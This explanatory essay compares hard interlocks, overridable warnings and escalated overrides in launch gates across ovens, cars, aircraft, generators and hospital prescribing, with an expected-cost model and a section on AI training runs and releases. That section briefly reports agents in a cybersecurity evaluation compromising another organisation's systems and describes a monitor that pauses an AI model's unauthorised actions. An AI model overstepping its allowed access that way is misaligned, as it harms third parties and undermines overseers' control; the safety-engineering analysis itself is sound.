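# Hard interlocks and overridable warnings in safety-critical launch gates

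## Launch gates, interlocks and warnings: the basic terms

A launch gate is the set of checks that a hazardous operation must pass before it starts or moves to its next stage. Launch crews use one before a rocket lifts off, hospitals use one before a patient receives a prescribed dose, and banks use one before a trader's order reaches the market. AI companies now use them before some large training runs and some releases. Each check tests a condition, such as whether a door is closed or a dose is within range. If the condition is not met, the effect can range from a line of text on a screen to a motor that will not turn, and the designer has to choose how strong the effect should be for each check separately.

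### The oven door and the seat belt

A household microwave oven has safety interlocks that stop it from producing microwaves when someone opens the door and keep it from starting while the door is open. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products* requires at least two per oven. At least one must be impossible to operate with a finger or with any object that has a straight insertable length of 10 centimetres, so a cook cannot bypass it with a spoon handle. No single broken component may disable them all. Each oven must also have a monitor that, if a monitored interlock fails, disables the oven until someone repairs it.

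The cook has no button to bypass any of this, so it is a hard interlock, or hard block. A hard interlock is a check that physically or technically prevents an operation while its condition is unmet, and that the person running the operation cannot override.

A seat-belt chime tests an equally simple condition but leaves the decision to the driver. For the 1974 model year, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required something much closer to the oven door, an ignition interlock in every new passenger vehicle. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the car would start only with the driver in the seat and the belts either latched or pulled more than four inches out of their stowed position. Regulators hoped to prevent two common tricks that drivers had used against earlier reminders, which were fastening the belt and tucking it behind the seat, or knotting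 it so that it could not retract.

The seat belt interlock sometimes kept a car from starting because weight sensors in the front passenger seat mistook luggage or groceries for a person, according to a newspaper article, The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. This is a false block, a stop imposed on an operation that was in fact safe. The cars had a button for starting the engine when the interlock malfunctioned, but the button sometimes failed too. Many drivers tampered with the system, in some cars just by unplugging it. Disabling a check for a time, with or without permission, is a bypass. Congress ended the experiment in 1974, and its ban was still in the U.S. Code (2009) decades later. Under the ban, no federal standard could require a belt interlock, or a buzzer that sounded outside the eight seconds after the driver turned the key.

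People's goals probably explain part of the difference. Hardly anyone wants to heat food with the oven door open, so the oven's interlock almost never blocks anyone. The car's interlock blocked every driver who disliked wearing a belt, as well as some drivers who were wearing one.

Hard interlocks can also break. *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector*, a letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to all oven manufacturers, describes a case of excessive exposure. A bare connector came loose, touched the terminal next to it and became welded there. This one fault took every interlock out of the circuit, and the oven then ran with its door open. Engineers call a check fail-closed if its own failure stops the operation, but this oven could still run after its interlocks failed.

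### How strong a check can be

Four strengths cover most of what designers build.

| Strength | Effect when the condition is unmet | Who can let the operation go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Information about the hazard appears; the work continues | No one needs to |
| Overridable warning (soft block) | The operation halts for a response | The person running it |
| Hard interlock with an escalated override | The operation halts | Only someone else, such as a supervisor or a pharmacist |
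| Hard interlock with no override | The operation halts | No one, until the condition is met |

An escalated override is permission to pass a block, given by someone other than the person running the operation. Strictly, it isn't a kind of check, but it deserves its own row because involving a second person changes the situation a good deal. That person may be under less pressure to get the job done and has to be given a reason for the override.

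By these definitions, the seat-belt chime is only an advisory, because the car still drives if the driver ignores it. It would be an overridable warning if the car would not move until the driver pressed a button marked "drive anyway". The 1974 interlock is harder to classify, because regulators meant it as a hard block, but a driver with a bypass button within reach could lift the block alone.

Finance has the clearest terms. In the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, a regulator's decision about a bank's trading controls, a "hard" block stops a trade that hits a control threshold, and an individual trader cannot override it. A "soft" block is triggered the same way, but the trader can override it and send the trade. The definition of a hard block leaves open whether someone more senior could lift it.

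Hospitals use these terms more loosely, which matters because much of the research on alerts comes from hospitals. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, count an alert as a hard stop if it prevents the action altogether or requires a third party to override it, a definition that covers both of the table's bottom rows. The review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* has a similar definition, in which a doctor may get past a hard stop by consulting a pharmacist or a specialist, while a soft stop usually needs only an acknowledgement. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, however, a hard stop is any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on, and a soft stop is one that the prescriber can close without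 making a decision. Under that definition, a prompt that reads "are you in compliance?" and can be cleared by answering "yes" could count as a hard stop, though the table would class it as an overridable warning. Readers of a study that finds hard stops effective should therefore check who could override them.

Besides an override, the two other ways past a requirement are a waiver and a bypass. A waiver is a recorded decision to proceed in a named case although a stated requirement is unmet. For example, a launch director signs that a particular rocket may fly with a particular sensor out of tolerance. A bypass has a wider reach because it switches the check off for every operation until someone switches it back on, including operations nobody had in mind at the time. Leveson (2006) singles out maintenance and testing as the dangerous times in her lecture slides, *Basic Design for Safety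 Principles*. Technicians have good reason to disable an interlock then, and the design has to prevent them from leaving it disabled when the system goes back into service.

### Why warnings come low in the order of precedence

System safety engineering is the discipline of finding hazards in a design and removing or reducing them. Its practitioners rank the remedies in an order of precedence. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military programmes, lists five steps. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material. If that is not feasible, they should change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe. The third step is to add engineered features and devices, including interlocks. The fourth is to add warning devices, and the last is to use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

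Warnings rank low because they reduce risk only if a person notices, believes and obeys them. The standard's risk scoring reflects this. It rates each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic (a death, for instance, or a loss of $10 million or more), and by probability, from frequent down to improbable and finally "eliminated". A hazard counts as "eliminated" only if it is actually removed, regardless of any training or warnings. A catastrophic hazard rated improbable is still a medium risk. For the two worst severities, designers should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone. An older military wording, which AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence* reproduces, was stricter and prohibited using a warning, caution or other written advisory as the only protection against such hazards without a specific waiver.

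The Department of Defense describes its list as running "in order of decreasing effectiveness", but includes no measurements with it. In *Safety Hierarchy*, Marc Green, a writer on human factors, calls the ranking a useful rule of thumb that almost everyone applies, not a scientific principle. He compares several published versions, which differ in the number of steps and in the order of the lower ones. Training may well be more effective than a warning in some jobs. But all the versions rank measures that depend on the user's behaviour below those that do not.

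Green groups controls by how much cooperation they need from the user, which is more helpful to a gate designer than the numbered lists. Safe designs and tamper-proof guards need none. Guards that people can forget or defeat need some, and warnings, training and procedures depend almost entirely on it. By this grouping, an interlock that a driver can unplug is weaker than one sealed inside an oven, although both are on the same step of the military list.

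According to Green, people ignore warnings because they are tired or in a hurry, because they have seen others ignore the same sign without harm, and because they have seen many warnings in their lives but few accidents. Warnings work best on newcomers who already believe there is a risk and worst on people who see none, so they tend to fail where they are most needed. Green cites research from the 1980s to the early 2000s to support his claim that warnings frequently fail outside the laboratory, but he gives no failure rates. The order of precedence is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't enough to determine how much better a block would be than a warning in a particular gate.

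A designer can combine remedies. The microwave rule requires both interlocks and a permanent label telling users not to run an oven with, among other things, a damaged sealing surface, which a door switch might well not detect.

### Before the start and after it

Leveson lists three uses for an interlock: to keep an event from happening by accident, to keep it from happening while some condition holds, and to make sure that one event comes before another. A launch gate typically needs all three. A rocket's engines must not light because of a stray signal, while people are on the pad, or before the crew has finished its preparations.

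All of this happens while the system is still in a safe state, meaning it can wait without causing harm. A rocket on the pad can usually wait, and so can an unsent trade or a training job in a queue. To block a launch, the gate only has to leave things as they are, and a false block mostly causes delay. Leveson advises starting in the safe state and requiring a deliberate act to leave it. Railway signals, for example, stay at "danger" until someone sets them to clear.

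Protection is harder once the operation is under way. It has to detect the hazard early enough and then move the system into a safe state, which does not always exist. A nuclear power plant can shut down and a spacecraft cruising between planets can enter a sleep mode, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a surgeon who stops halfway leaves the patient worse off than before surgery. Designers of unstable aircraft, which no pilot could fly by hand, therefore fit an analogue backup system with fewer functions instead of an off switch.

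Even when a system can be stopped, how it stops matters. Leveson distinguishes cutting the power to all circuits, finishing the current task and then stopping, and stopping at once but leaving the power on because cutting it could do damage. If a rocket goes off course, the protective action may be to blow it up, and a destruct system can cause harm if someone sets it off by mistake. A block that would delay a launch by an hour on the ground might therefore lead to deaths in flight, which is a strong reason to put demanding checks before launch.

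Waiting is not always safe, though, because the operation is sometimes the remedy for a harm already in progress. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, summarises a trial of a hard stop that kept doctors from prescribing two drugs together. The hard stop prevented the combination far better than a milder warning did, but the researchers ended the trial because it delayed a drug that several patients needed.

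Leveson warns that whoever restarts a system after a halt must confirm that it is in a safe state before continuing from where it left off.

### What counts as a launch in AI

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run is the long computation that adjusts them, often on thousands of chips. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which engineers can test, resume from or return to. In reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training, the model attempts tasks, a scoring process rewards some results, and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. A frontier RL run is a large RL run on a developer's most capable models.

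Starting a training run is a launch because the run itself can do harm. In RL the model acts, and it may write and execute code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) placed frontier RL runs among the company's highest-risk work because they can combine an advanced model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. OpenAI was then holding back its largest planned frontier RL run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company had "restarted" the run on 28 August. The two statements don't make it quite clear whether the run had already begun before the hold, but a gate should treat a restart as a launch either way.

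A checkpoint does nothing while it is stored on a disk, so its launch is the moment someone loads it and lets it act, whether in a test, in further training or as a tool for the company's own staff. Tests count as launches because a model can do harm during one. OpenAI has reported that agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation compromised another organisation's systems. The risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so not every company draws the line at public release.

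A model update is any change to a model in use, including new weights, changed safeguards or a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text). Its launch is the moment it reaches users. If the update turns out badly, the developer can often return to the previous version, which is called a rollback. The previous version is therefore something like a safe state, although a rollback cannot undo harm already done or recall weights that other people have downloaded.

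AI safeguards also vary in strength, sometimes within one product. OpenAI runs a monitor on its Astra model that can pause a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then get an overridable warning, which asks them to review the action before continuing. When another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops.

A launch gate differs from the oven mainly in the condition it tests, because a switch can detect whether a door is closed but not whether a model is safe to release. One answer is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this approach to older safety-critical industries. A gate can block a launch until a safety case exists, but someone still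 has to judge whether its argument is sound.

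## Choosing a block, an escalated override or a warning for each check

Each check in a gate needs its own strength, which a designer can largely choose by answering five questions about the check. The answers also provide rough numbers for calculating when a hard block is better than a warning, and when an escalated override is better than either.

### Five questions about one check

The designer of a check starts by naming the hazard, which is the harmful event itself and not the reading that triggers the check. For a bank's check on the size of a trader's order, the reading might be "an order above $50 million", while the hazard is that a trader types an extra zero and sells ten times what the client wanted. Someone can estimate how often that mistake happens and what it costs.

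The choice depends partly on whether waiting is safe. An unsent order can usually wait a few minutes, though in a falling market each minute may lose money. In some operations, waiting can go from safe to unsafe within a second. Once an airliner passes its take-off decision speed, the crew is committed to flying. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes aircraft in which the fire bell stays silent after that point, even if the sensors have detected an engine fire, until the aircraft reaches perhaps 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed. Presumably even an advisory could do more harm than good at that moment.

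The choice depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. The bank can buy the shares back at a loss, so the harm is roughly the size of that loss, whereas a radiation dose cannot be undone. Leveson recommends taking critical steps in increments, with feedback, so that someone can correct a mistake before it does much damage. If the bank releases a large order in slices, it can use a weaker check on each slice than the whole order would need.

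The designer needs to know how often the check misses a real error and how often it stops a valid action. A limit on order size, for example, misses every mistyped order below the limit and stops every large order that a client really placed. False alarms cause delay, and, as Leveson points out, people also become insensitive to a warning that appears too often.

Finally, the choice depends on whether the trader has information that the check lacks. The trader may, for example, have the client on the phone. But a trader who has typed an extra zero also believes the order is right, so confidence alone proves little. An override is useful only if people override false alarms more often than true ones. In some cases it is hard to think of anything the operator could know that would justify an override. Inagaki gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Its pilots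 applied maximum thrust to climb away from the terrain but had left the speed brakes extended. Hardly anyone would want both at once, so he thinks it may be reasonable to let the automation retract the brakes by itself.

### A rule for comparing the designs

The five answers correspond to seven quantities. The values below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
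|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a launch has a real hazard | 0.02 |
| s | Chance that the check catches a real hazard | 0.9 |
| f | Chance of an alarm on a safe launch | 0.05 |
| H | Cost of the harm | 1, 10 or 100 |
| D | Cost of one false block | 1 |
| o_h | Share of true alarms that people override | 0.6 with a warning, 0.1 with an escalated override |
| o_f | Share of false alarms that people override | 0.9 with a warning, 0.7 with an escalated override |

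A plain warning fails to prevent harm when the hazard is real, the check catches it and the person carries on anyway. The expected cost per launch is p·s·o_h·H. People also obey some false alarms, which costs (1−p)·f·(1−o_f)·D. A hard block stops every hazard that the check catches, so its only cost is the false blocks, (1−p)·f·D. Comparing the two totals, a hard block beats a plain warning when

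p·s·o_h·H > (1−p)·f·o_f·D

The left side is the harm people let through by overriding true alarms, and the right side is the delay they avoid by overriding false ones. Equivalently, the hard block is better if H/D is larger than the number of false alarms per true alarm multiplied by o_f/o_h. The ratio o_f/o_h measures how well people can tell true alarms from false ones, and it equals 1 if they can't tell them apart at all.

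*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a closely related rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It also weighs the prior chance of a failure, the rates of misses and false alarms, and the consequences of right and wrong decisions. But it needs separate error rates for the person and the machine, whereas here the person only responds to alarms that the check has already raised.

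Suppose 20 of 1,000 launches have a real hazard, and the check catches 18 of them. It also raises 49 false alarms among the 980 safe launches.

- With a warning, people override 10.8 of the true alarms on average and obey 4.9 of the false ones. The cost is 10.8H + 4.9.
- With an escalated override, the second person lets 1.8 hazardous launches through and holds back 14.7 safe ones. Reviewing all 67 alarms at 0.1 each adds 6.7, so the cost is 1.8H + 21.4.
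- With a hard block, the 49 false blocks are the whole cost.

| Cost over 1,000 launches | H = 1 | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridable warning | **15.7** | 112.9 | 1,084.9 |
| Escalated override | 23.2 | **39.4** | 201.4 |
| Hard block | 49 | 49 | **49** |

The warning is the best design until the harm is about 1.8 times as bad as a false block. The escalated override is best from there to about 15.3 times, and the hard block is best above that. If nobody is available to review alarms, the hard block becomes better than the warning at about 4.1 times.

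These totals leave out the two hazards that the check misses, because they add the same amount to every design's total. When H is 100, that amount is 200, about four times what all the false blocks add. A designer who already has a hard block in that case should work on making the check catch more hazards.

The results depend heavily on how people behave, so measured override rates, most of them from hospitals, should replace the invented ones where they exist. If the reviewer approves alarms just as readily as the operator would, the escalated override prevents no more harm than the warning, and its loss is 6.7 higher. The hard block's figure is also based on the assumption that nobody bypasses it, which can fail, as it did when drivers unplugged their seat-belt interlocks. If someone has switched the check off for a share b of the launches, the hard block's loss becomes 49(1−b) + 18bH.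 With H at 100, this is higher than the escalated override's loss once b exceeds about 9%. Leveson advises making it quick and easy to return a system to operation after a stop, since people are then less likely to bypass the protection. This lowers both D and b in the formula.

### When the chance or the size of the harm is unknown

This rule is hard to apply to a new AI model. Nobody has launched the model before, so there is no record from which to estimate p. If it can do things that older models could not, those models may be a poor guide, and H could be far larger than anything the company has experienced.

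The rule still helps, because a designer can work out how large p would have to be to change the choice. With the other values from the example, the ranges are as follows.

| | Warning cheapest | Escalated override cheapest | Hard block cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | p below 4% | 4% to 14% | above 14% |
| H = 10 | p below 0.34% | 0.34% to 2.9% | above 2.9% |
| H = 100 | p below 0.033% | 0.033% to 0.33% | above 0.33% |

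When hazards are rare, a tenfold increase in H lowers the thresholds roughly tenfold. People who disagree about both p and H may therefore still agree on the design if their values of p·H fall in the same range.

Suppose H is 100 and the designer thinks p is either 0.001 or 0.02. If p is 0.001, the expected loss over 1,000 launches is 59 with a warning, 29 with an escalated override and 50 with a hard block. If p is 0.02, the losses are 1,085, 201 and 49. Wrongly choosing the hard block adds about 21 to the expected loss, while wrongly choosing the escalated override adds about 152. The escalated override is therefore the better choice only if the designer is at least about 88% sure that p is 0.001.

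When H is unknown, the expected loss depends on its average rather than its most likely value. If there is a 90% chance that H is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000, the most likely value favours a warning, but the average is about 101, which clearly favours a hard block. The loss from a hard block can't exceed f·D per launch, or 50 per 1,000 launches here, whereas the loss from a warning grows with H without limit.

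Under this reasoning, anyone who assumes a large enough H can justify a hard block on anything. But the rule multiplies H by s, the chance that the check catches the hazard, and s may be close to zero for a test designed for older models. A hard block on such a test causes delay and prevents almost nothing. D can be uncertain too. It is small if a release can wait a week, and large if the release repairs a safeguard that attackers are already exploiting. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected cost. A company might refuse any launch whose chance of catastrophe exceeds a fixed limit, whatever harm the delay causes.

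It seems reasonable to start a new model with strict checks when delay does little harm, and to relax them as evidence comes in. This works only if someone investigates each stop, because a blocked launch produces no outcome that would show whether the alarm was true.

### The dispute over final authority

The rule quantifies an old argument about whether automation should prevent every state that its designers judge dangerous, or the operator should be able to use any control at any time. The safety podcast DisasterCast's *Operator or Automation?* calls this the "Question of Final Authority" and finds the same dilemma in speed limits for cars, railway signals and the dose limits on infusion pumps.

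In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, Rogers (1999) argues for letting the operator override. He says that a designer who rules out an override must have foreseen every contingency, which nobody can do, and that trying to design out pilot error may only replace it with designer error. Rogers was an airline captain who chaired a committee of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union with an obvious interest in pilots' authority.

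Rogers's best example is an interlock on an early version of the Airbus A320. Reverse thrust would be disastrous in the air, so the interlock blocked it until both main wheels carried weight. In 1993 an A320 landed in Warsaw in very bad conditions and slid on the wet runway. The wheels carried too little weight to release the interlock, so for a time the pilots had no reverse thrust or any other means of slowing down, and the aircraft could not stop on the remaining runway. The accident report recommended studying an emergency control that would work regardless of the aircraft's logic. According to Rogers, the system was later changed so that weight on one wheel would partly extend the speed brakes and press the aircraft onto the ground, but the pilots still got no override.

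Gerard Holzmann, a software researcher at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argues in IEEE Software against leaving the decision to the operator, because people decide in a hurry and sometimes misread the situation. He cites two accidents in southern Germany. In February 2016, a railway dispatcher near Bad Aibling decided that a delayed train could safely enter a single-track line that the automatic system had closed. The driver had to ignore the alarms and hold down a button to keep the brakes from stopping the train. It hit an oncoming train at full speed on a blind curve, killing at least 11 people. In 2002, two aircraft collided in mid-air near Überlingen. One crew received an instruction to climb from a collision-avoidance system, but a controller who had just noticed his own mistake told them to descend, and they obeyed him. The other crew was also descending, following the instruction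 from its own system, and 71 people died.

A second person's approval does not guarantee that an override is safe. The override at Bad Aibling was escalated, since a dispatcher, not the driver, granted it, but it failed because the dispatcher had misjudged the situation. The conditions for granting an override are therefore as important as who grants it.

Holzmann's own railway history also includes an accident that supports Rogers. In 1975 two trains collided head-on near Warngau, less than 20 miles from Bad Aibling, because the new timetable had them passing each other in the middle of a single-track section. Courts sent the planner to prison for making the mistake and the dispatchers for missing it.

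Collecting accidents on either side won't settle the matter, because accident lists include overrides that killed people but rarely include overrides that saved people or disasters that a block prevented. Inagaki also thinks that qualitative discussion cannot resolve who should have authority, and calls for mathematical models, simulations and experiments. In terms of the rule, Rogers is worried about f, the alarms that designers got wrong, and Holzmann about o_h, the true alarms that people override. These quantities differ between checks, so Rogers and Holzmann can both be right about different checks in the same machine.

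### Flight-envelope protection

Aviation has tried both hard limits and limits pilots can override to keep an aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it stays controllable and structurally intact. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the pilot's inputs before they reach the control surfaces, so the computers can also limit those inputs.

Airbus mostly uses hard limits. According to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), in the normal mode of operation the computers limit the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air, which causes a stall if it is too large), speed, pitch, bank, structural load, and loss of the aircraft's energy. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets only as much climb as the computers allow.

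Boeing's 777 has soft limits. As the pilot nears one, warnings appear and the control column becomes harder to pull, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed the limit. The 777 also has a guarded switch that shuts off the primary flight computers, and Rogers found no comparable switch in the Airbus design. The difference may be partly due to the controls, since he mentions unpublished research suggesting that a gradual rise in force works poorly on a small sidestick like the one Airbus uses. If so, Airbus may have had little choice.

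Pilots who favour soft limits want to be able to pull harder than the 2.5 g design limit to avoid hitting a mountain, even if doing so bends the aircraft. Rogers, quoted in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics bubble of protection* (1999), remarked that structural integrity is "more severely compromised by terrain impact". The computer correctly identifies the load as dangerous, but obeying the limit is more dangerous in this case. The simple rule doesn't account for the harm that stopping a real hazard can cause.

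In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control off San Francisco and recovered from a near-vertical dive by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, damaging the tail. A hard limit could have prevented the recovery. Airbus replied that its protections would have kept an A320 from entering the dive. Both claims are plausible, and we can't tell from the accident which is right.

Pilots from Rogers's committee flew simulated escapes from terrain in an Airbus A330-200 and a Boeing 777-300. The 777's soft limits gave no distinct advantage in the basic manoeuvre. The pilots reached a target pull-up faster and more consistently in the Airbus, whose hard limits let them pull the stick fully back without fear of stalling or overstressing the aircraft. The evaluation team still preferred soft limits, but called this a subjective judgement based on situations that designers might not foresee. Because it comes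 from a pilots' union, the result is fairly strong evidence that a hard limit can help people use most of a machine's performance. It provides little evidence about rare emergencies, which the tests did not reproduce.

Accident statistics don't resolve the dispute either. Airbus reports that accidents involving loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. But its examples of such aircraft include the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of hard limits from that of soft ones. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in ways other than envelope protection.

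A hard limit also depends on accurate sensors. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 was climbing on autopilot when it pitched down and began descending at up to 4,000 feet per minute. Ice had blocked two of its three angle-of-attack probes, according to *Airbus AD Revisited* (2015) in the trade publication AIN. The crew stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet, and none of the 109 people on board was hurt. According to a directive from the European regulator, EASA's *AD No.: 2014-0103* (2014), if two or three probes stick at the same angle, the stall protection may activate when no stall is near. As the aircraft speeds up relative to the speed of sound, the computers then pitch the nose down, and pulling the stick fully back may not be enough to counter this.

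The interim remedy gave pilots a way around the block. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) describes an emergency procedure that begins with switching off two of the three units that supply air data to the computers. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* also required American operators to add emergency instructions for the A330 and A340. The crew could now bypass the protection, but only if they knew the procedure and diagnosed the fault in time, which would have been slower than using a labelled switch.

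Losing a hard limit can also be dangerous, because a crew used to flying with it may be poorly prepared to fly without it. Airbus designed its protections to survive any single failure, but several failures may disable some or all of them. On Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, the airspeed readings disagreed, probably because of ice, and the computers changed to a mode without stall protection. The crew then stalled the A330, did not recognise the stall, and crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) warned that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them.

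An aircraft in flight has no safe state to wait in, so a false block can do as much harm as the hazard itself. If H equals D in the rule, only frequencies matter, and the hard limit is better if pilots would wrongly override true alarms more often than they would rightly override false ones. That seems likely for stalls on airliners because several sensors rarely fail together, but nobody has published both counts in a form that would settle it. Even Rogers's committee wanted the 777 to automatically retract speed brakes left out during an emergency climb, as Airbus aircraft did.

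Engineers added a manual override to the F-16 fighter's hard limits after pilots encountered a deep stall that its designers had not predicted. The limits left pilots too little control to recover, so their last option was to eject.

### Battle short switches

Military equipment often has a battle short switch, which keeps a machine running when its protective devices would otherwise shut it down. The switch is for emergencies in which stopping is worse than damage. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for electronics technicians, describes one that keeps a computer running despite overheating, and explains that it is usually needed only in battle.

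The alarm may be accurate. The computer is overheating and may be ruined if it keeps running, but shutting it down in combat could do far more harm. A designer can't set one strength of check that suits both peace and war, because the harm from stopping for the same fault differs so much between them. The switch lets someone on the spot decide whether to keep the computer running.

On the 200-kilowatt generator in the US Army manual *TM 9-6115-730-10*, the override switch bypasses every protective device except those for overspeed and short circuits, and the emergency stop still works. Those two protections probably stay active because a short-circuited generator can't supply its load and one that spins too fast may break apart. The manual *TM 9-6115-669-13&P*, which covers a generator for a radar system, lists low-level and serious faults separately. During certain phases of the radar's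 operation, the generator keeps running despite faults in oil pressure, temperature, voltage or battery charging, but it still shuts down for a wrong frequency or an overload.

In the rule's terms, designers of these generators have sorted the checks by whether any plausible emergency could make continuing worthwhile. Where one could, the operator can bypass the check alone, so only the other checks are hard interlocks in the strict sense.

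The switches are also hard to turn on by accident or leave on unnoticed. *TM 9-6115-729-10* specifies a hinged red cover that the operator must lift and a yellow light that stays on while the protections are off. The U.S. Army's *TM 9-6115-639-13* reserves the mode for emergencies and warns that prolonged use could damage the generator and expose people to electric shock. The risk of shock makes the decision harder, since the person who flips the switch may be risking someone else's life as well as the equipment.

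A soldier cannot use battle short to start a faulty generator. The engine will not start unless the battle short switch is off, and the operator can lift the switch's cover and turn the protections off only once the engine is running.

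## How often people dismiss warnings, and what hard blocks cost

Most real-world data on how often people override warnings comes from hospitals and web browsers, where software logs each warning and how the person responded. Hospitals have also tried hard blocks in place of milder measures, so there is some evidence of the problems hard blocks cause as well as those they prevent.

### A trial that an ethics board stopped

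Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Many of the drug combinations that hospital software flags hardly matter, but the bleeding risk makes this one a good candidate for a hard block. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of such a block that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010.

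The trial began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one group, the ordering system blocked orders for either drug if the patient was already taking the other. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk, as hospital policy already required.

Prescribers could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second route only seven times. The researchers called the block a "nearly" hard stop because prescribers could bypass it. It was a hard interlock with an escalated override, the phone call, and one exception that prescribers could claim without anyone else's approval.

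The researchers hoped that prescribers would not reorder the drug within ten minutes. They did not reorder it after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the blocked group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the same alert would have appeared in the control group. The block outperformed a phone call from a pharmacist, which is probably harder to ignore than a message on a screen. The block's effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

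But four patients in the blocked group did not get a drug they needed on time. One received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin one and three days late. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board stopped the trial after six months. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the same board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that a control group would be unethical.

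In the trial, the hard block quadrupled the rate of the desired response, but it also delayed treatment even though prescribers had a way around it. To judge whether the benefit outweighed the delays, we would need to know how many bleeds the block prevented, which the researchers did not measure.

If prescribers in the blocked group had behaved like the control group, they would have given the desired response to about 26 alerts instead of 111. The block therefore gained about 85 desired responses, or 21 for each delay. However, the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients. If the same percentages hold per patient, the block kept perhaps 23 patients off the combination, or about six for each delay. On this rough estimate, the block was worth having only if keeping one patient off the combination prevented, on average, at least a sixth of the harm expected from one delay.

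The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. It allowed an exception for urgent need of the antibiotic, but not for urgent need of warfarin. Prescribers who ordered warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic saw an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic first. Two of the four delays involved warfarin, and a better list of exceptions might have prevented those two.

### Hard stops and overrides in other hospitals

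Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops in health records. Roughly 80% to 90% of the studies that measured an effect on care or on patients' health reported an improvement. Hospitals are probably more willing to publish successes than failures, so the true success rate may be lower. Only four studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones, and the hard stops did better in three. Unintended consequences included delayed care and staff avoiding the blocked step. In passages quoted by TechTarget, a trade news outlet, the reviewers attribute unintended consequences partly to a lack of user testing, and mention one study in which staff probably accepted the hard stops because they were rare.

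In 2024, a specialist hospital in Shanghai used prescription checks of three different strengths side by side. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the 123,914 prescriptions flagged by the hospital's software were never issued.

| Level of check | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share not issued |
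|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or record a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The reminder was close to useless by this measure. But the figures don't isolate the effect of the check's strength, and may exaggerate it, because each level covered different errors. Across all levels, the hospital stopped 68% of prescriptions with a questionable dose or frequency and under 2% of those with a questionable indication (the condition the drug was supposed to treat). A single rule also had a large influence on the figures. In April 2024 pharmacists changed the dosage rules for a children's nasal spray, and prescriptions flagged for its dose rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, that spray accounted for 37% of everything the hospital stopped. Doctors had also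 revised 15,410 of the prescriptions that were issued, so an issued prescription doesn't always mean that the doctor ignored the alert.

Some of the warnings also went to a pharmacist, if one was online and the doctor had recorded a reason. If the pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds, the prescription went out. Pharmacists decided 1,089 cases in time and approved 80% of them. This was not strictly an escalated override, because doctors could still overrule a pharmacist who disapproved, and did so in 60 of 220 cases.

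Override rates elsewhere are often higher. An earlier review cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) put them at 49% to 96%. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports override rates of up to 90% for drug interaction warnings.

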